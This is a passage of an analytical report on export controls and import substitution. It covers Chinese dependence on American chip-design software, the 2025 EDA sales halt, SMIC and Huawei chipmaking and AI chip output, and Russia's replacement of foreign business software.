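2. A synthesis program translates the code into logic gates, small circuits that it picks from a library made for a particular manufacturing process.
3. A placement and routing program decides where each gate goes and how the wires run between them. A phone processor has billions of transistors, so nobody could do this by hand.
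4. Checking programs calculate whether signals will arrive in time and whether the layout obeys the foundry's rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires.
5. The designers send the finished layout to the foundry, which makes from it the masks that print the circuit onto silicon.

The simplest way for a vendor to control a customer's chip-design work is through the licence key, a file that the software checks at startup and that expires on a set date. Customers also depend on the vendor for updates, because each new generation of chips brings physical effects that older versions don't calculate.

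The foundry's data is the hardest part to replace. A foundry supplies a design kit for each of its processes, containing the layout rules, the library of gates and mathematical models of transistor behavior. The foundry and the EDA vendor develop the kit and the software together. The foundry makes and measures test circuits, and the vendor adjusts its software until the predictions match the measurements. The foundry certifies that version of the software for that process only after they match.

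A small mismatch between the software's predictions and the finished chip can ruin a product. Suppose a program calculates that a signal takes 0.50 nanoseconds to travel a chip's slowest path, but it actually takes 0.55. The designers expect the chip to run at 2 gigahertz, but it fails above about 1.8. They find this out only after the foundry has made the masks and the first chips, which takes months and, for advanced processes, costs many millions of dollars.

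A new EDA vendor therefore needs good programmers, a foundry that will share confidential data and spend time on test circuits, and customers who will risk a product on its software. A Chinese vendor that works mainly with Chinese foundries will also struggle to prove its software on processes more advanced than theirs.

### Huawei's tools and the chips they did not cover

ITIF counts chip-design software among the essential inputs that Huawei bought from American companies. In a speech in February 2023, Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company and its Chinese partners had developed their own chip-design tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above, and would finish testing them that year. If the tools work, Huawei can design many chips for network equipment, cars and industrial machines without American software. Xu's claim did not cover advanced phone and AI processors, which are made with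 newer processes below 14 nanometres.

Other Chinese vendors also handle some design tasks better than others. Empyrean, the largest, offers complete sets of tools for designing display panels and analogue chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage. These chips have far fewer transistors than a processor, and many use old manufacturing processes. For large digital chips, Empyrean has sold individual programs that customers combine with American ones, so those customers still need an American vendor.

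In the same year that Xu claimed Huawei had tools for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above, the company began selling phones with a 7-nanometre processor. Its engineers must have designed that chip with something else. They may have had newer tools that Xu did not mention, but more likely they did at least some of the work with American programs that Huawei had obtained before the cutoff or through other channels.

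CSIS judges that people can very likely carry design software across borders undetected. Users can also try to defeat the licence check, or set back a computer's clock so that an expired key still works. Nobody outside the companies knows how common this is in China, and a firm that does it has good reason to hide it.

Restricted customers have sometimes also obtained genuine software from the vendor. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls between 2015 and 2021 in sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List. It paid the US government $140.6 million in net penalties and forfeitures.

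An old or unlicensed copy of design software lets engineers keep designing chips for the processes it already supports. This prevents a short-term loss of capability but doesn't make them self-reliant. They can't get faults corrected or ask the vendor to adapt the program to a new process, and a foundry has less reason to support software that its other customers have stopped using. Chinese vendors also miss the bug reports that would help them improve their own software.

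### The halt to EDA sales in 2025

Until 2025 most Chinese chip designers could still buy ordinary American design software. US controls applied to companies on the US Entity List, such as Huawei, and to tools for the most advanced chips. In late May 2025 the US government abruptly extended the controls to ordinary tools and to customers throughout China.

In *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), the head of Siemens's software business said the company received its letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security on 23 May. The letter covered two broad classes of electronics software and technology that exporters can normally send to most Chinese customers without a licence. Synopsys received a similar letter on 29 May, after publishing its quarterly results, and withdrew its financial forecasts for the rest of the year (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence faced the same kind of licence requirement.

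The vendors stopped selling to Chinese customers, cut off their access to restricted products and ended technical support. Programs already installed would generally have kept running, without updates, until their license keys expired. Customers whose keys expired while the restrictions were in force had to stop work or find another program. Investors expected Chinese vendors to gain, and shares in Empyrean and its smaller rival Primarius jumped.

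On 2 July the Bureau withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, and Synopsys (2025) began restoring access. Siemens announced the next day that it had resumed sales and support. The halt had lasted 40 days for Siemens and 34 for Synopsys. The reversal may have resulted from June trade talks in which the US government reportedly agreed to ease several technology restrictions, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025).

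### What Chinese customers bought afterwards

Cadence's sales in China rose after July 2025, when American vendors' sales there should have fallen if the halt had led Chinese firms to abandon their tools. The figures below come from OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* and, for the latest quarter, Cadence's accounts.

| Quarter | Cadence's revenue from China | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $139.4 million | +19% |
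| April–June 2025 (halt begins) | $120.7 million | −6% |
| July–September 2025 (halt ends) | $245.0 million | +56% |
| October–December 2025 | $174.9 million | +2% |
| January–March 2026 | $189.4 million | +36% |
| April–June 2026 | $236.2 million | +96% |

Delayed orders explain only part of the jump in the third quarter of 2025. In the four quarters before the halt, Cadence earned an average of $149 million a quarter from China. The second quarter fell $28 million short of that average, but the third exceeded it by $96 million. Some customers may have bought extra in case the restrictions returned. Cadence also sells specialised computers for testing designs. These would keep working through another halt, and a few large deliveries can make one quarter's revenue unusually high.

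The 96 percent rise in the latest quarter overstates the growth, because the halt had depressed revenue in the comparison quarter. Cadence's purchase of an engineering software business in February 2026 also added to its revenue. A comparison over a longer period is more reliable. From July 2025 to June 2026, Cadence's revenue in China was about $845 million, 48 percent more than in calendar 2024, while its revenue elsewhere grew by 23 percent.

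Cadence's sales in China are a better sign of substitution before the halt. Its *Segment Reporting* lists revenue from China of $680 million in 2023, $573 million in 2024 and $680 million in 2025. Revenue elsewhere grew by 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, so China's share of the total fell from almost 17 to 13 percent. Chinese vendors may have taken some of that business, but Cadence's sales in China were already uneven. They rose by 68 percent in 2020, the year after Huawei's listing, and fell by 7 percent in 2021, according to Tickergate's *Cadence Design Systems (CDNS) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown*.

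Synopsys did worse than Cadence. In September 2025 it told investors that the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China and hurt its sales of ready-made circuit designs. Some of Cadence's growth may therefore have come from Synopsys's customers.

Chinese vendors were still much smaller. Empyrean's sales in 2024 were about 1.2 billion yuan, or $170 million, less than a third of what Cadence earned in China that year. In the first half of 2025, its sales grew by about 13 percent, or roughly $8 million. That period included almost all of the halt, but a chip designer needs much longer than that to test a new tool and trust it with a product. Firms may have begun such trials in 2025 without buying any less from Cadence, but Cadence's accounts rule out a general move away from its products in the year after sales resumed.

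### Why the business system was easier to replace

Huawei could decide what MetaERP had to do. When an old function was not worth the effort, the company could change its own procedures to do without it. Chip designers cannot choose their software's functions this way, because the foundry's manufacturing process determines what the software must calculate.

Mistakes are also easier to find and fix in business software. Huawei could check its new system against two decades of records, and an accountant who finds a wrong entry can correct it the same day. An error in a chip design may stay hidden until the chips come back from the foundry. This makes engineers reluctant to try an unproven tool, so its maker has a hard time proving that it works.

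The demands on EDA software also change faster than those on business software. The basic rules of bookkeeping are much the same as when Huawei bought its first system, so a team that takes three years to catch up can keep up afterwards. But in the three years it takes to develop tools for one chip process, the leading foundries may move on to the next.

Finally, Huawei had no legal way to get Oracle's support back, whereas most Chinese chip designers regained their American tools within six weeks. Many of these designers still use foreign foundries. The phone maker Xiaomi, for example, has TSMC make its 3-nanometre processors, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026). Xiaomi needs TSMC-certified software to design them, and a Chinese tool tuned to a Chinese foundry's process would be of little use.

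## Chinese chipmakers under export controls

Unlike Xiaomi, Huawei has not been able to order chips legally from TSMC since September 2020. It now relies mostly on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which makes its most advanced chips with Dutch machines built for simpler chips. By late 2026 DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was serving users on Huawei's AI chips. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide less than 4 percent of the computing power that its American rival Nvidia ships.

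### Lost services and lost goods

The export controls cut off services as well as goods. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, and Chinese factories lost much of the help that came with foreign machines. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen, reports that before October 2022, equipment makers helped Chinese customers plan their factories, repair machines and trace production faults. Some also did contract research for them on advanced manufacturing processes.

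The restricted goods were chipmaking machines, AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to feed data to an AI processor quickly. A company can stockpile goods before a cutoff or smuggle them in afterwards, but it can't stockpile repair visits from an engineer.

The main steps, drawn from the CSIS analysis, American Affairs and Epoch AI, were:

| Date | Control |
|---|---|
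| July 2019 | Under US pressure, the Dutch government cancels a licence to sell SMIC an EUV machine, the most advanced kind of lithography equipment |
| August 2020 | The revised foreign direct product rule stops TSMC making chips for Huawei |
| December 2020 | The US government puts SMIC on the Entity List and blocks equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometres and below |
| October 2022 | The US government restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China, as well as Americans' work for advanced Chinese factories |
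| Late 2022 | YMTC, a memory maker, loses US equipment and the servicing of machines it already owns |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands tighten their own equipment controls |
| December 2024 | The US government restricts HBM and more equipment; CXMT, China's largest memory maker, loses US machines the following month |

Throughout this period, Chinese factories could still buy many foreign machines for making older types of chips. Some of those machines work equally well on advanced production lines.

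### Stockpiles of machines, wafers and memory

Chinese factories used the time between these steps to stock up on equipment. According to CSIS, the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales in China faster than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. In July 2024, the heads of two Dutch suppliers, ASML and ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were still absorbing the equipment they had. Allen infers that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

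SMIC seems to have secured enough ASML lithography machines to process about 70,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month in its two advanced Shanghai factories, according to American Affairs. Huawei is building its own factories in Shenzhen and Dongguan and has ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024. It probably bought some of them through intermediaries.

The memory stockpile was even larger relative to need. Epoch AI reports that Chinese companies bought 13 million 16-gigabyte HBM stacks in the last few months of 2024. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has 128 gigabytes, or eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were wasted. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

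Huawei's purchases from TSMC through shell companies included about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers, bought in 2024 through a company called Sophgo. Engineers who took apart a Huawei 910C AI chip found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Much of the apparent success of Chinese AI chips in 2025 therefore depended on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained by evading the controls.

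Stockpiling also works against domestic substitution. A factory with uninstalled American machines doesn't need Chinese ones yet, and Allen suggests this as one reason Chinese toolmakers' growth slowed a little after 2021.

### Making 7-nanometre chips on older machines

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The shorter the light's wavelength, the finer the pattern can be. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of about 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China.

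With one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart at the closest. A "7-nanometre" chip, despite the name, has no lines that close together, but some of its wires are only about 40 nanometres apart. SMIC gets there with a well-known technique called multiple patterning. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The machine prints lines 80 nanometres apart, and the factory etches them into the wafer.
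2. The factory coats the wafer again, and the machine prints the same lines shifted by 40 nanometres, so that they fall into the gaps.
3. After a second etching, the lines are 40 nanometres apart.

The finest layers need more rounds. Factories often replace some exposures with thin films deposited along the sides of the first lines, but this also adds steps.

The extra steps reduce output because a layer that needs four exposures takes up roughly four times as much machine time, and SMIC can't simply order more machines. The extra steps also ruin more chips. If the second pattern lands 4 nanometres off, the gaps between wires alternate between 36 and 44 nanometres instead of all being 40, and a wire may touch its neighbour. If 40 extra steps each spoil 1 percent of the chips, about a third are lost.

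Defects reduce yields most for large chips because a single defect can ruin the whole die. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of a Huawei phone processor's 137-square-millimetre dies work, the same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. At that rate, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres, would work.

Manufacturing defects probably explain why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has smaller dies than the 910C. Each of its two dies is about 400 square millimetres. At the same defect density, 35 percent of them would work. A wafer fits about 100 of the new dies, compared with 60 of the old ones, so the number of working dies per wafer would rise from about 11 to 35. Smaller dies have less computing power, however, so Huawei has to compensate with better memory and faster connections between chips.

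Outsiders can only guess at the real yields. American Affairs cites reports of fewer than ten good Ascend dies per wafer and an analyst's assumption of thirty. At those rates, 100,000 wafers would yield either fewer than 1 million good dies or 3 million, and each Ascend chip needs two.

SMIC has kept improving its manufacturing process. The newest version, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep about a twofold lead through 2030.

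### The shift to Chinese tools

In 2023 Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China, by CSIS's calculation, or about 15 percent according to the investment research firm Bernstein. Almost all of it was for older kinds of chip. The average hides large differences between types of machine, as American Affairs describes them in early 2026:

| Type of machine | What it does | Main Chinese makers | Position |
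|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Cuts the pattern into the wafer | AMEC, Naura | Large-scale use in memory factories; AMEC had installed over 5,000 chambers by the end of 2024 and Naura claims 3,000 |
| Deposition and heat treatment | Adds thin films and hardens or alters them | Naura | In use for advanced chips as well as older ones |
| DUV lithography | Prints the pattern | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | On trial at SMIC for 28-nanometre chips, about three years late |
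| EUV lithography | Prints the finest patterns | A group led by Huawei | Prototype only |
| EUV mask writing | Draws the pattern on the mask | None known | Would need imported machines |

Chinese toolmakers are strongest in the steps that come after printing. SMIC's workaround, multiple patterning, needs a lot of etching and deposition, so it has created more work for Chinese machines.

The Chinese government has pushed factories to buy domestic chipmaking tools. American Affairs reports that in late 2025 officials began asking for at least 50 percent of the tools in new production lines to be domestic. The guidance is unofficial and probably unwritten, but officials usually reject proposals that fall short. They are more lenient with advanced chips, for which good Chinese tools may not exist. A rising domestic share from 2026 onwards may therefore reflect the guidance more than the quality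 of the tools.

YMTC has gone furthest in replacing foreign tools. It reportedly has a production line that uses only Chinese tools and plans to equip a whole factory the same way. But the claim is hard to reconcile with the limited capabilities of Chinese lithography machines, and some machines on the line may still be foreign.

A lack of money has rarely held back Chinese chipmakers. The third phase of the national chip fund has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), but officials have been slow to spend it after corruption scandals in the earlier phases. A separate fund, launched in late 2025, is eventually meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan for chips, AI and other technologies. Officials also disagree about who should get the money. The planning commission backs Huawei, which leads a network of about 2,000 companies, while the industry ministry wants to support a wider range of firms.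 Other chipmakers complain that Huawei poaches their engineers.

Recent financial results show the controls have not stopped the industry from growing. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. But the company singled out power-control, specialty memory and controller chips, which mostly don't need its 7-nanometre process.

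CXMT's revenue rose sevenfold from a year earlier to 118.7 billion yuan. The company's chief executive credited higher output and higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT expanded after losing American machines, but the shortage makes its success look greater than it was.

### Huawei's AI chips in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its breakdown shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

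| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of the chips contain foreign HBM. The share is about two-fifths when measured by computing power, because Epoch's scale gives the 910C more weight than the 950. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch infers them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. Even so, the breakdown is consistent with an April 2026 US congressional finding that China's AI industry still depends on Western supply.

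Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, and less than a sixth that of Nvidia's B300 in the number format that suits the B300 best.

The 950DT compares less badly with Nvidia's B300 per dollar. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, and a B300 about $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but both chips move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Moving data quickly matters a great deal when a model is answering users, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly.

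DeepSeek's experience suggests that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips run AI models well. On 1 December 2026, the company published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them. It said the system already handled a substantial part of its traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, then received about 138 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

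DeepSeek said each chip processed 929,600 tokens of input a second, according to *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). But 97.2 percent of that input repeated text the system had already processed, so it could reuse stored results. The chips calculated only the other 2.8 percent afresh, about 26,000 tokens a second. An Nvidia system would benefit from stored results too, and DeepSeek did not compare the two systems.

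Training a new model is harder than running a finished one, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers failed to complete a run. But in January 2026, the AI company Zhipu and the state-owned operator China Telecom said they had trained advanced models on Huawei equipment alone. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a similar claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic AI chips.

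Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a version with 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. In the larger system, data traveling between distant chips must pass through shared connections that may be congested, so software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips.

Satellite images give an independent check on how much of this equipment is in use. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the servers could use from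 the size and number of rooftop cooling units, and then estimated which chips Huawei was selling a few months before each building opened.

The estimates for Horinger range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. This compares single sites rather than countries. By August 2026 Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, and two other Chinese sites may be as large or slightly larger. Based on current building plans, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

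Huawei shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips in September 2026 because demand in China exceeds what it can make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. TechNode has since reported that Huawei's cloud business is offering Ascend 950 computing to customers abroad. Neither development is strong evidence of whether buyers prefer Huawei's chips. Most customers in China can't freely buy Nvidia's best products, and Epoch notes that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

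### What remains out of reach

Without EUV machines, SMIC can't make chips much denser than it does now. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produces EUV light. The prototype is still far from a machine that can print chips. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so such a machine has to work in a vacuum and use extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. A factory also needs nearly flawless masks, special light-sensitive films and ways to keep the mirrors clean.

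Reuters put the date for working chips at 2030 or later, and Epoch also expects Chinese EUV machines only after 2030. In the most optimistic scenario in American Affairs, Huawei's network makes small numbers of chips with such machines in 2027, but that scenario is based on unconfirmed accounts from people in the industry.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the more immediate shortage. CXMT makes mostly older generations of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Smuggling in ten times the entire domestic supply would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

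Some estimates overstate the gap in volume between Huawei and Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's figures, 57 times Huawei's 2026 output would equal half of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. No one expects Huawei to grow that much, so on either estimate its output would remain less than half of Nvidia's.

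Huawei's long-term plan is to get around the lithography problem by stacking processor dies. It calls the method LogicFolding and is starting with phone chips, which are small and stay fairly cool. Ascend chips are due to follow in 2030. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster version of its overall chip roadmap in September 2026, but they still think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies from 2028.

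### Whether the controls created a market for Chinese tools

Chinese toolmakers have advanced since 2022. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues in American Affairs that export controls are the main reason. Without them, he writes, Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. A factory that can buy a proven American etching machine has little reason to risk its chips on an untried Chinese one. The Chinese toolmaker then never learns what goes wrong in mass production, so its machines stay inferior.

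According to Triolo, the controls broke this circle. YMTC had been able to play American and Japanese suppliers off against each other, but after 2022 it had to make do with AMEC and Naura, whose engineers could watch their machines run every day and improve them. Triolo expects that by 2028 every new Chinese factory could operate with half its tools made in China, even without government support, which he says would have been inconceivable in 2022.

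Allen had already argued against this view in the 2024 CSIS analysis. The Chinese government, he points out, wanted to replace foreign equipment long before anyone restricted it. Its 2006 innovation plan already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, published in September 2015, set these targets for equipment:

- by 2020, half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes made in China;
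- by 2025, 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes, and a Chinese-made version of the DUV machines that SMIC uses;
- by 2030, a Chinese-made EUV machine.

Subsidies also began before the broad controls of 2022. The national chip fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021.

These facts show that the government wanted domestic tools, but not that factories would have bought them. After more than a decade of such policies, Chinese makers had at most about 15 percent of the home market in 2023. That share covers all equipment, so it isn't directly comparable with the targets. But it suggests that plans and subsidies had not overcome the factories' reluctance, which supports Triolo on this point.

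Allen also argues that China made the most progress where no controls applied. Bernstein concluded in 2024 that the country would probably beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. China also came to dominate solar cells, and the machines for making them, without any American controls, and its electric car industry grew with help from Tesla. Chinese companies can therefore catch up without a cutoff.

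The comparison between solar and chip equipment doesn't show that cutoffs have no effect. Governments restrict the technologies that are hardest to copy, because restricting easy ones would achieve little. Progress in those fields would be slower with or without controls. Allen himself attributes the difference mainly to complexity, so the comparison can't isolate the controls' effect.

His figures on research spending are more useful. Spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the 2022 controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up. Allen gives a plausible reason why it didn't, which is that the same controls cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. But Triolo's argument is mostly about customers, and a toolmaker's research budget doesn't show whether factories had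 become more willing to buy Chinese tools.

Allen and Triolo are also partly arguing about different counterfactuals. Allen accepts that the American ban on sales to ZTE in April 2018 made a deep impression on Chinese leaders. In 2019 YMTC had more than 800 people, some of them from its suppliers, working full time to remove American technology, although it did not yet face significant controls. This supports both Triolo's claim about a world with no controls at all and Allen's view that by 2022 Chinese companies were going to keep looking for substitutes whatever Washington did next.

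Triolo and Allen disagree mainly about what would happen if the controls were relaxed now. Triolo thinks that selling American tools to China again is the only way left to slow the Chinese toolmakers. Allen thinks no change of policy would persuade China to give up on replacing foreign equipment.

Purchase records for individual factories would largely settle whether losing access to American machines drove the switch to Chinese ones. YMTC lost access in 2022, while CXMT could buy American machines until January 2025. If CXMT switched to Chinese etching machines in 2023 and 2024 as quickly as YMTC did, losing access did not drive the change. If it switched only after its own cutoff, Triolo is right about the mechanism. The test would be imperfect, because CXMT had good reason to fear that it would be cut off next.

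Most of the equipment for hybrid bonding remains free of export controls, and Chinese companies appear to be importing it. Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon with thousands of tiny copper contacts, and Huawei needs it for its plan to stack dies. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonder, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Naura showed a Chinese bonder in March 2026. The imports are consistent with Triolo's view that factories with a choice still prefer the foreign machine, although some of the buyers may be stockpiling again.

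## Russian companies after Microsoft, SAP and Oracle left

Before 2022, most Russian organisations kept buying foreign products even when their government told them not to, much like the Chinese chip factories that could still buy American machines. In early 2015 the Russian digital ministry approved a plan that required government agencies to buy only programs from the register of domestic software. For state companies, the target was 50 to 70 percent Russian software by the end of 2021. They reached 30 to 35 percent, and even this figure is inflated, according to Re: Russia's analysis of the Russian IT industry, *The Boom Has Gone to Prices* (2025). The ministry itself used Microsoft Teams until 2021.

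Russian companies kept using foreign software partly because most had built their systems around it and needed time to change, as the head of Russia's software developers' association said in 2016 (quoted in Sherman's 2024 DFRLab study). Russian firms had a popular search engine, Yandex, and social network, VK, but offered little to large companies that needed software to run their accounts and factories. In 2021 SAP, Oracle and Microsoft held 60 percent of the Russian market for business management systems, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian IT Growth Faces an Uncertain Future*. Reliance on foreign products was lower across the economy as a whole. *Оценка снижения эффективности российских компаний от ухода зарубежных вендоров ИТ-продуктов* (Найденова and Теплых, 2023) found that 6,000 Russian companies depended on average about equally on domestic and foreign digital products.

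### Which withdrawals forced a quick change

SAP stopped selling in Russia in 2022 and later said it would end support for Russian customers by the end of 2023, according to *Российский ERP-рынок* (Ким, Смирнов and Джибилова, 2026), a market review by the Moscow consultancy Axenix. Neither step switched off systems that customers had already installed.

Russia's database market shrank by half in 2022, to 21.7 billion roubles, after Western vendors stopped selling there. Customers probably stopped buying and kept using the databases they had. If most had switched to Russian ones, the new purchases would have filled much of the gap. Re: Russia's *Growing Locally* (2023) reports that market participants estimated 60 percent of private companies had halted new IT projects, mainly because Russian alternatives were missing or poor.

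The end of vendor support causes problems gradually. Igor Bogachev, who runs the Russian industrial software developer Tsifra, compared an unsupported program to a "black box". When something around it changes, bugs appear, and only a developer with access to the source code can fix them. Companies told Axenix that they could usually solve these problems, but that costs were rising and fewer and fewer specialists were available to help.

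Users whose subscriptions expired had less time to replace their software. Kurbatova's *Prospects for Import Substitution in the Russian IT Sector under Sanctions Pressure* cites a May 2023 report in the business daily Vedomosti that half of Russian companies had been unable to renew licences for foreign software.

Users could try to keep running installed software after its licence expired, but they had no such workaround once a cloud account was closed. An American order of June 2024 gave Russian companies three months to move their data out of American cloud services for business management and design software. *Инсорсинг, коробочные решения и облачные сервисы. Тенденции, предпочтения российского бизнеса*, a survey report from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, found that businesses expected to rent more Russian cloud infrastructure. They had also brought more IT work in-house to keep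 control of their systems.

A company could therefore lose its online office programs within weeks and still run its factories on SAP years later. The cutoff forced the quickest changes in services that were fairly easy to replace and put the least immediate pressure on the systems that were hardest to replace.

### A deadline that moved from 2025 to 2036

On 30 March 2022 Putin signed a decree on critical information infrastructure, which includes the computer systems and networks of government bodies, banks, power companies and other essential organisations. It banned new purchases of foreign software for the most important systems from the next day. State bodies and state companies also had to stop using software from "unfriendly" countries on those systems by 1 January 2025.

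Companies soon asked for more time. In spring 2023 energy firms requested an extension to 2026 or even 2028 and warned of energy shortages, according to bne IntelliNews. The government held to the date, but many organisations missed it. The deadlines then moved as follows, according to Re: Russia, CNews' *Критическая инфраструктура не успевает перейти на российское ПО* (2026) and Коммерсантъ's *Софт-меры* (2026):

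| Decision | Covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Important systems of state bodies and state companies | 1 January 2025 |
| 2023 | State companies' operating systems, office programs, antivirus and virtualisation software | 1 January 2025 |
| 2023 | State companies' databases | 1 January 2026 |
| November 2025 | Critical infrastructure (ministry's plan) | 1 January 2028, or 1 December 2030 with an extension |
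| November 2026 | First and second categories of critical infrastructure | 1 September 2028, or 2031 or 2036 with an extension |
| November 2026 | Third category, about 92 percent of the systems | 1 January 2036 |

The categories reflect how much damage a computer incident could do. For most of the systems, the deadline is now eleven years later than the original. The delay doesn't prove that Russian replacements are missing, because third-category systems have until 2036 whether or not a suitable program exists.

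For the first two categories, an extension depends on a development project or contract. If a state-approved project to write the missing software finishes by 1 March 2028, the owner has until 2031 to install it. If the project starts between 2026 and 2028 and is still unfinished on that date, the owner has until 2036. The five extra years leave little incentive to finish the project on time.

The government has not yet set penalties for missing the new deadlines. The digital minister announced a bill in November 2025 to fine companies that missed the deadline, and CNews reported proposed fines of 2 to 3 percent of revenue. In June 2026 he was still talking about preparing such rules, according to ComNews' *От первого дедлайна к новому графику. Импортозамещение оставило нерешенные задачи* (2026). Pavel Kalyakin, who heads a Russian software company, said in November that organisations have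 little incentive to move faster without clear consequences, according to ComNews' *Правительство РФ ввело новые правила для КИИ* (2026).

The government did widen the obligation, however. Since September 2025 it has applied to every owner of an important system, including private companies.

### Tax relief and subsidies

The state also made it cheaper to develop software. It cut IT companies' profit tax from 3 percent to zero, offered smaller firms loans at 3 percent interest, and gave IT workers cheap mortgages and exemption from the military draft. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said investment in Russian IT products was 521.9 billion roubles in 2022 and 300 billion in 2023.

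Some of this help came late or didn't last. The government announced about 20 billion roubles of grants in late 2022, but bne IntelliNews reported the following year that the government had missed its May deadline for choosing the recipients. At the end of 2023 banks began raising the rates on existing cheap loans, saying the state had not compensated them. Profit tax came back in 2025 at 5 percent, still far below the standard 25 percent.

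Others in Kalyakin's industry valued the guaranteed customers more. Alexei Smirnov, chairman of the software company Bazalt SPO, said tax breaks and preference in state purchasing were more efficient than direct payments from the budget.

### What Russian vendors gained

In the second half of 2022, revenue at the largest Russian software developers and integrators rose by more than 28 percent, while foreign companies' revenue in Russia fell by an average of 62 percent. Russian developers sold almost 2.5 trillion roubles' worth of software and related services in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024, according to Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, quoted in Interfax's *Sales of Russian software total 2.5 trillion rubles in 2025* (2026).

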